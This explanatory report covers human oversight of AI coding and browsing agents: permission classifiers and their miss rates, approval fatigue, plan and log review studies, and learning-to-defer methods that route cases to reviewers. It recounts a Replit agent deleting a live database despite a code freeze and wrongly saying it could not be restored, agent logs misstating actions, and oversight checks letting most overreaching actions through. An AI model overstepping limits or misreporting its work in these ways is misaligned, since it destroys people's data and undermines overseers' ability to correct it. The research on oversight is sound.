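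Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid about 800 false alarms in every 10,000 actions. After a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually just tries another route without disturbing the developer. But many false alarms would slow the agent down, and after 3 in a row the developer would have to answer prompts again.

Auto mode did far worse in an outside test whose tasks deliberately left the agent's limits vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode let through 81% of the overreaching actions. The test took place in April, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since. The tasks were also much more ambiguous than ordinary work, so the figure is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use.

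When it is unclear whether a developer has permitted an action, the developer has an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could not make much use of this advantage because they were not working on their own projects. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook an obviously dangerous command among many prompts, but weaker evidence of whether they would notice that an agent had misunderstood their own request.

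### From approving to interrupting

Before auto mode existed, experienced users had already started to approve fewer actions and monitor the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

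Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by stepping in when necessary instead of approving each action.

The reasons for interrupting support only part of this conclusion. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People clearly do steer the agents they watch, but neither study measured how often they prevent harm, and a command that deletes files can finish before anyone has read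 it.

The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Developers seem to want such pauses. In the survey, 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted one before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. These questions come up less often than prompts to approve routine commands, and only the user can answer them. Removing both the questions and the prompts saves time, but the user loses the chance to correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

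Anthropic argues in the February study that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this position. Its later experiment supports the position when applied to routine commands, where people added almost nothing to the classifier, but gives no reason to drop approval for rare actions with serious consequences.

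### An instruction is not a limit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

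Lemkin's instructions called for a human in the loop, but nothing enforced them. The agent had the access it needed to change the database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent followed it.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. Lemkin recovered the data manually, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent. To reverse an agent's mistake, people need a way to check the damage without relying on the agent's account of it.

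Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by changing the system. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction, without requiring a person to approve anything.

Many developers still rely on written instructions. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied 481 public files in which developers had written rules for Claude Code. Only about 4–16% of the security rules the study identified had a matching control built into the product, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. For the rest, developers had to add their own check or trust the model to obey. Nothing in the files showed which rules the system could enforce.

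In auto mode, the classifier blocks actions that the user has ruled out in conversation. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and a limit can be lost when this removes the message that stated it. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic's documentation therefore recommends a "deny" rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode.

Fixed rules work only where a developer can specify the forbidden action in advance. Yan contrasts a ban on the command `npm publish`, which releases a software package to the public, with an instruction never to put customer secrets in logs. Claude Code can enforce the ban by matching the text of the command. A fixed rule can't enforce the instruction about logs, because someone or something has to judge what counts as a secret.

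## Approving a plan, watching the work or checking the result

When no fixed rule can determine whether an agent's action is right, a person has to judge it, and the designer has to choose when. The user can approve a plan before the agent starts, watch the agent work, or check the result. Each stage exposes different errors. A user reviewing a travel plan can see that the agent has misunderstood the destination, but not that it will later pick the wrong flight. If the user checks only the result, the agent may have already paid for that flight.

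Experiments suggest that people miss many errors whether they are approving a plan, watching the work or checking the result. Clearer plans and records have made users more confident, but researchers have not yet shown that these help users catch more errors.

### Four kinds of oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents at work.

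| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Listed forbidden actions and wrote standing instructions | The agent sometimes ignored the instructions |
| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | Developers did not know how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log and stopped it if it went wrong | Correcting the agent midway was unreliable, so some developers started again |
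| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | Each fix could alter other code, so developers had to review everything again |

The division into four comes partly from the interviewers, who asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

Most of the developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because they gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly and they could easily check at the end. They talked most about reviewing afterwards, and had found ways to shorten it. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One developer had released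 a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before.

A larger survey from October 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*, gives a rough idea of how common each approach is. Of 107 software practitioners, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. About half checked the result at the end, and about half set limits beforehand. Only 31% reviewed changes step by step, while 40% let agents run with little active monitoring. These results do not contradict the interviews, because respondents could choose several answers and someone can interrupt an agent occasionally without watching it all the time.

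### Taking part in planning and in execution

Neither the interviews nor the survey measured whether oversight improved the results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation and spent no real money. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. It first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action.

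The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first accepted whatever the agent planned and did. The second could edit the plan, and the third could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent proposed it. The fourth could do both. The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
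|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

On average, involvement made no significant difference to success, but the effect depended on the task. Taking part in planning raised success on the currency exchange task and lowered it on the alarm task, while taking part in execution raised it on the Japan trip task. The other differences could be due to chance.

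Involvement also had drawbacks. People who worked on the plan reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who took part in execution reported more effort. The researchers paid the group that did both for ten minutes more than the expected half hour. People were also less confident about whichever stage they had worked on.

That lower confidence did not make them better judges of the agent. After the planning stage, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and counted the answer as right if the person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups were right about 50% of the time. Trusting every plan would have produced the same score, because three of the agent's six plans were flawed.

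Most people trusted nearly everything. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. The flawed plans were for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the higher risk did not make most participants suspicious.

### Why a plausible plan misled people

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and, separately, to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan put both transactions under one main step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", and described each correctly in the sub-steps. A reader comparing the plan with the request would find nothing missing. But the agent could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

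To prevent this, the user had to split the step in two. A tutorial had explained the rule, but only 10–13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. Those involved only in execution could not fix the problem even if they noticed it, because the system did not let them add a step after the work had begun.

The plan misled people because it described sensible steps without showing what the software would do with them. He and colleagues suggest displaying the expected action beside each step, so users can see what the plan and their edits would do. The one-action rule was specific to this system, so the low success rate is weak evidence about newer agents. But users of any agent face a similar problem if they cannot tell how it will interpret a step in its plan.

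For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this error. Checking each action raised the success rate from 3–6% to only 22–23%. Across all six tasks, 33% of the cases with a flawless plan (235 of 717) ended with a wrong result.

### How editing made good plans worse

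The plan for the alarm task was already correct, and letting people edit it cut the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then carried it out alone. The quality of the other two correct plans also fell after editing, although success on those tasks did not change significantly.

This is partly because editing a flawless plan can't improve it and may make it worse. As with overriding an AI's verdicts, changing its plan helps only if people correct more errors than they introduce. These participants could not tell which plans needed correction, and being invited to edit may have made them think something was wrong. They deleted steps 394 times but split them only 126 times, although the currency plan needed a step split.

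He et al. conclude that designers should adapt the degree of involvement to the task and the user. This is difficult because editing is most useful when the plan is flawed, but participants in the study trusted flawed plans about as readily as good ones. They could not have decided for themselves when to get involved.

### Supervising an agent in a browser

Some systems let the user step in at several moments. Magentic-UI, a research tool from Microsoft, is an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files inside a sealed-off environment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes its controls. The user can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any time. The agent must get approval before doing anything irreversible, and it presents its final answer with a summary of how it got there.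 Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, also lets the user take over.

A person using Magentic-UI is therefore in the loop for irreversible actions and on the loop for most others. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, earlier studies found that Magentic-UI and two similar systems performed better with a person's help than alone. But people can help only if they notice that something has gone wrong. The researchers tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

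In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three set tasks at once. Among the attempts they finished, the result was wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the correct answer.

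The agent's log was sometimes wrong too. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart according to the log. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

Most participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back later. This gives up the chance to intervene early, and the participants who returned to a long log found it repetitive and hard to follow. The agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because they happened to be watching at the right time and the other because the agent raised the question.

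### A clearer record and the same missed errors

People might find errors more easily in a better summary than in a long log. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three formats: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. However, the tasks differed between formats, which may explain some of the difference.

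People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. They had judged the method, but the agent had made its mistake in applying it. A flowchart makes such mistakes easy to miss because it shows that the agent looked up a price, but not whether it read the right one.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a redesigned record and linked each item to the relevant screenshots and log entries. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the redesigned record for four and the ordinary one for the other four.

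| | Ordinary record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 15% faster with the redesigned record, although with only 12 participants even this gain is uncertain. The small rise in correct judgements could easily be due to chance. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either record, a catch rate of 54%. The two extra correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers.

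Green check marks may help explain why people became more confident in their mistakes. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check, which made the error more convincing. Marks from an independent check, such as a second program that opened the web page and read the price again, would be a stronger safeguard.

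### Plans that mark the agent's guesses

A plan is less likely to mislead if it shows which parts are guesses. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, November 2026) presents a tool that does this for coding agents. The agent must label each important assumption by its support: evidence in the project's files, an outside source, a test it will run later, or nothing. It also lists what it could not inspect, the alternatives it rejected and the requirements the finished work must meet. The developer can reject or comment on each assumption individually.

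The design was based on interviews with ten practitioners. Six skimmed or hurried through plans, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code later. One described a plan that looked sound but could not work because it did not account for a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

Felder and colleagues then asked 16 developers to plan one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8 minutes without it. The developers used the extra time to ask for more, making 20 requests for tests or evidence with Waypoint compared with 6 without it, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do compared with 7.

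The developers also felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unaided. Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two modes. People similarly felt surer with the redesigned record for Magentic-UI without a measured gain in understanding. With Waypoint, however, the developers did make more substantial changes to the plans.

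Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 assessable commitments that developers had added to the Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. Better review can't be the only reason for the difference, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to test its work against each criterion and record the evidence. Most of the commitments that agents neglected in the ordinary plans were tests or final checks of this kind.

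The study also does not show whether the extra ten minutes prevented any errors. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but so did 16 that agents produced without any plan. The tests did not cover everything, since one implementation passed without the planned changes to the website and mobile app. The researchers did not plant flaws in the plans, so the study could not measure how often reviewers catch them.

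Even careful review of a plan is a poor substitute for checking the result. Liu and colleagues, cited by Felder and colleagues, studied 16,991 runs by programming agents and found that the agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow. Poor plans also led to worse results than no plan.

### Whether agents weaken their overseers

These experiments lasted about an hour per person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse with longer use, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they reason that people who hand over a task lose the skills they need to supervise it. An agent also produces more text than anyone can read, which encourages its users to skim.

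They add that training could make this worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make users less likely to review carefully, so their next approvals are even less informative.

The experiments support part of this argument, since users do miss errors and are more likely to accept a wrong result when the plan or record looks reasonable. But participants missed errors from the start, so the experiments can't show that using agents made people worse at finding errors. Anthropic's planted-command test showed a decline within a session, but fatigue may explain it, and a break could fix that. Evidence of lasting skill loss comes from longer studies, including some in cancer screening. The training loop remains a hypothesis, and Mitchell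 and colleagues describe it as a potential loop.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that these will not solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface removes the fatigue of a long shift. The Magentic-UI studies support the point about trust. Waypoint gives some support to the view that better tools can solve the problem, since a better format led developers to ask for more evidence.

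A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could reward the wrong behaviour.

They propose six groups of remedies and recommend combining them:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before they see the agent's |
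| Decision design | Users set limits on what the agent may do without approval, and review related actions as a batch |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the user catches |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Users take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval |

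Requiring more effort from people is unlikely to be enough on its own. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants worked harder when they edited plans, but they made some good plans worse. Recording a decision before seeing the AI's had no clear advantage either in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where doctors who gave their own diagnosis first did no better than those who saw the AI's first.

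Limits that users set beforehand can also fail. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having an AI model review it. For most of the rules, people chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person then approved them.

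Planting errors is the remedy that most directly addresses the gap in this evidence, because it measures what share of errors a person catches during real work. An organisation could use the result to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training, or whether the review is worth keeping. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. Reviewers might also learn to look for the planted errors and pay less attention to the rest.

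## Deciding which cases go to a person

Once an organisation knows what share of errors a reviewer catches, it can work out which cases to send to the reviewer. The system then handles most cases alone and defers to a person only when a review is expected to prevent enough harm to justify its cost. The calculation is simple if the costs and error rates are known. But a reviewer's accuracy can change with the number and kind of cases they receive, and most studies that account for this use simulated reviewers.

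### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being harmful, and the harm would cost *L*. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of harmful actions cuts this to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, but each review costs *k*. The review therefore saves *p* × *c* × *L* on average, and is worth doing when:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

The invoice assistant gets 8 of 400 payments wrong, so *p* is 2%. If the clerk takes two minutes per invoice and costs €30 an hour, *k* is €1. Suppose the clerk catches 75% of wrong payments and the company can never recover the money, so that *L* is the amount of the invoice. A review then pays for itself when 0.02 × 0.75 × *L* is more than €1, which is true for invoices above about €67.

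Reviewers also block good actions by mistake. If they block a share *f* of good actions and each mistake costs *B*, the rule becomes:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

If the clerk wrongly blocks 20 of the 392 correct payments, and each mistake costs €10 in late fees and phone calls, the total is €200 over 400 reviews, or €0.50 per review. This raises the threshold from €67 to €100.

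The next table applies this to a month with 300 invoices of €40 and 100 invoices of €600.

| | 300 invoices of €40 | 100 invoices of €600 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's time | 10 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Cost of reviews and mistaken blocks | €450 | €150 |
| Wrong payments stopped, on average | 4.5 of 6 | 1.5 of 2 |
| Loss prevented | €180 | €900 |

Reviewing only the large invoices saves 10 hours and leaves the company €270 better off than reviewing everything, but the clerk stops only 1.5 of the month's 8 wrong payments instead of 6. A sensible policy can therefore have a low overall catch rate, if the errors that get through cost little.

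The threshold rises quickly when the reviewer pays less attention. At the 17% catch rate that Anthropic's testers had early in a session, only invoices above about €440 are worth reviewing. At their later rate of 5%, the threshold is €1,500, so even the €600 invoices would not be worth checking. Severe harm can still justify a review by an inattentive person. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth €1 million, a reviewer with a 5% catch rate saves €5 per review on average.

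When an automatic check runs first, *c* should be the share of the check's misses that a person catches. In Anthropic's test, people caught 5% of the classifier's misses, so *c* would be 5%, not their overall catch rate of 13.6%.

Estimating these quantities also takes human work. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines how to automate as much work as possible while limiting the error rate among the answers a system releases. Experts must first evaluate some of the system's output, and the paper derives a minimum for that effort.

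### Deferring when the system is unsure

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace research on this choice to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between a machine's accuracy and the share of cases it declines to answer. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer and a fixed penalty, *d*, to each declined case. A system that is 90% sure of its best answer has an expected penalty of 0.1 if it answers, so it should decline only if *d* is less than 0.1. In general, the system should answer when its confidence is at least 1 − *d*. If the penalty for passing a case to a person is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer whenever it is at least 95% sure.

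Chow's rule is the review rule with a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never blocks a good action. The condition then reduces to *p* > *k* / *L*, where *p* is the system's chance of being wrong and *k* / *L* is Chow's *d*.

Reviewers make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore proposed learning to defer, in which the system considers the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses when deciding which cases to hand over. They proved that this reduces to deferring with a fixed penalty when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

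One example is a system that detects skin cancer and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the system's uncertainty would send all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the system's uncertain answer. The system should also defer some cases where its confidence is fairly high, if the doctor knows that illness well.

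The difference matters even when the person's workload stays the same. Suppose the invoice assistant and the clerk each have a known chance of judging four kinds of invoice correctly:

| Kind of invoice | Assistant right | Clerk right | Who decides if the assistant defers below 90% confidence | Who decides if the more accurate one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill in a foreign language | 70% | 60% | Clerk | Assistant |
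| Unusual bill from a regular supplier | 92% | 99% | Assistant | Clerk |
| Blurred scan | 75% | 95% | Clerk | Clerk |
| Standard bill | 99% | 97% | Assistant | Assistant |

With 100 invoices of each kind, the clerk decides 200 of the 400 under either rule. Sending the clerk the invoices the model is unsure about results in 346 correct decisions, while sending the clerk the kinds that the clerk judges more accurately than the model results in 363.

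Deferral can also affect fairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased system should defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

### Training the predictor and the deferral rule together

Mozannar and Sontag express the aim as a single objective for two functions. The predictor *h* gives an answer *h*(*x*) to each case *x*. The deferral rule *r*(*x*) is 0 if the system decides and 1 if the person does. If *y* is the correct answer and *m* is the person's, training should minimise the average of:

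[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] × (1 − *r*(*x*)) + [*m* ≠ *y*] × *r*(*x*)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the predictor's errors only on cases the system keeps, and the person's errors only on cases it defers. The best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the predictor's best answer. If asking the person takes time or money, the designer can add a penalty to the second term. The best rule is then to defer only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the predictor's by at least that penalty.

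A neural network learns through many small adjustments, but this count of errors jumps between whole numbers and gives no direction for them. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train on a smoother formula, which treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer". For each training case, the formula to minimise is:

−log(probability of the correct answer) − [*m* = *y*] × log(probability of "defer")

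The first term pushes the network towards the correct answer, and the second towards deferring, but only on cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best solution to this formula makes the same decisions as the best solution to the original objective.

That proof assumes the network can learn any kind of function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the early training formulas lack a stronger property called realizable *H*-consistency. Without it, training a model that can learn only certain functions can fail to find a flawless combination of predictor and rule, even if one exists.

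A designer could instead train the predictor first and add the deferral rule later. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail, using an example with two groups of cases. The expert is always right about the larger group, and the predictor can only separate answers with a straight line. A predictor trained alone has to cover both groups and fits neither. When it is trained together with the rule, the larger group can go to the expert, so the predictor can fit the smaller one well.

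But this specialisation is risky if the expert is unavailable. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that joint training makes the predictor weakest on the cases it normally defers, which the system has to decide itself if staff are ill or the queue is too long. They therefore train the two parts separately.

### Sharing cases among reviewers with limited time

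A rule that looks at one case at a time can also overload people. If one analyst is better than the system and all their colleagues at everything, the rule sends that analyst every case. Alves and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai designed DeCCaF to avoid this. It takes a batch of cases, such as one day's work, and a quota for each analyst. It searches for the allocation of the whole batch most likely to produce correct decisions, giving more weight to costly errors.

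DeCCaF was tested on artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts and an AI classifier. In one scenario, a missed fraud counted about as much as wrongly rejecting 17 or 18 honest applicants. Errors per 100 cases added up to the equivalent of 4.58 missed frauds when the classifier decided alone, 4.0 when the system assigned cases at random, and 3.4 when DeCCaF assigned them.

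DeCCaF performed significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an applicant carried a very small penalty and the system raised few alerts, it did no better than random allocation. In that scenario, the model could not predict which analysts would be correct, so it had no useful basis for choosing between them.

Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to the best analysts, who may receive the hardest cases, make more errors as a result and look worse in performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new data about each person's accuracy.

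### When the reviewer tires

DeCCaF's quotas limit how much each person does, but the system assumes that people are as accurate on their last case as on their first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer of a coding agent's actions whose catch rate falls with the number of reviews. After ℓ reviews, it is:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

A reviewer with capacity *C* catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

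Each review therefore has a further cost, because it makes the clerk less likely to catch errors in later invoices. Suppose a clerk who tires in this way has done 25 reviews and still has 20 invoices of €600 to check. One unnecessary review lowers the catch rate for each of the 20 by two percentage points. At an error rate of 2%, that adds 20 × 0.02 × 0.02 × €600 = €4.80 to the expected loss, more than three times the €1.50 cost of the review.

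Turan applied the model to 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. An AI guard gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. Turan labeled 83 of the actions dangerous. The table shows what share of these got through because either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions escalated at the safest threshold | Danger let through at that threshold | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
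|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, compared with about 35 at the safest threshold. The extra reviews use up attention that the reviewer needs for riskier actions.

The simulation covered 125 actions and assumed a fatigue curve rather than measuring real people, and Turan acknowledges that the curve largely determines the result. If real reviewers tired more slowly, or recovered during breaks, escalating every action might be safest. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

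Escalating fewer actions helps only if the guard can tell which ones are safe to leave out. Turan's guard was poor at this. When Turan ignored fatigue and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

Even the labels for which actions are safe are open to dispute, and a formula that starts from the chance of harm cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as harm. Turan had a language model judge 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one 87.

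### Systems that adapt to fatigue

Turan's guard uses one threshold for the whole session. FALCON, the system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), changes its decisions as the person's workload grows. It counts the cases it has deferred and learns by trial and error when to defer, while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. It might give a hard case to a fresh reviewer but decide an equally hard one itself later, when the reviewer is tired.

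Zhang and colleagues simulated experts who improve as they warm up and then decline as they tire. On four image datasets, FALCON, a method for deciding which cases to defer to the expert, was more accurate than earlier deferral methods at every division of work between the AI and the expert. It also worked with fatigue patterns that were not in its training. However, the simulated experts all followed the same general curve, and they recovered only between sessions.

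*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) came closer to real behaviour. Its system learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes during a session, and can adjust when it finds out whether the expert's recent answers were correct. It was tested by replaying 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled pictures of animals and vehicles. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher for the three people than with a method that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

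These three people had labelled the pictures earlier and never worked with the system, so the test can't show how they would have responded to its choices. Mou and colleagues also point out that the system gets information about the expert's current performance only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered. They suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

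### How real reviewers change

Evidence from real people does not support a single fatigue curve. Mou and colleagues found nine picture labellers whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of a session, although all nine had passed attention checks. This shows large declines happen, but not how common they are.

Fatigue can also produce different kinds of error. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the cases without cancer early in the morning, but only 71.7% late in the morning. They raised more false alarms as the morning went on, which means a higher *f* in the review rule, whereas a developer with approval fatigue lets more errors through, which means a lower *c*.

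By contrast, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in accuracy during a session in which 226 people each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The researchers had chosen 150 images to avoid tiring people. Participants also had to choose between two answers for each image, whereas someone facing a long series of permission prompts can keep clicking "approve".

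Reviewers in the same job also change in different ways. Yu and colleagues followed 400 code reviewers and found that over time 52% approved more of the agents' code, 28% approved less and 20% did not change. An organisation that assumed everyone followed the average trend would misjudge many of them.

Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person check some of the work after a reviewer approves many changes in a row. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, because one who no longer does has probably stopped reviewing. Either sign could give an early warning of inattention, but neither measures how many errors the reviewer misses.

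### Deferral with real people

A few experiments have tested deferral on people rather than simulated experts, with mixed results. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI chose which cases to give them, whether or not they knew the AI was choosing.

What the system shows along with the case also matters. According to Pesenti and colleagues, a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues found that when people saw the AI's prediction on a deferred case, their answers shifted towards it. This could defeat the purpose of deferring, since a system that defers when its confidence is low hands over the cases where its prediction is least reliable.

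A system can also give advice only in some cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting how risky it is to release defendants before trial. People first made their own estimate, and the system showed them an algorithm's score only if the score was predicted to be more accurate than their own estimate. They made better predictions than people who always saw the score. As in learning to defer, the system compares the expected accuracy of the person and the algorithm, but here the person makes every decision.

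Pesenti and colleagues found that deferral systems tend to send rare kinds of cases to a person, because the training data contains few examples of them. The usual objective doesn't account for this problem. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three common methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the images with a collapsed lung. The person therefore sees a very different mix of cases than in ordinary work.

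To test whether this affects people, the researchers varied the mixture of galaxies. When half the images showed smooth galaxies, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified 62% of them correctly. Accuracy on the other type of galaxy also fell when that type was the common one.

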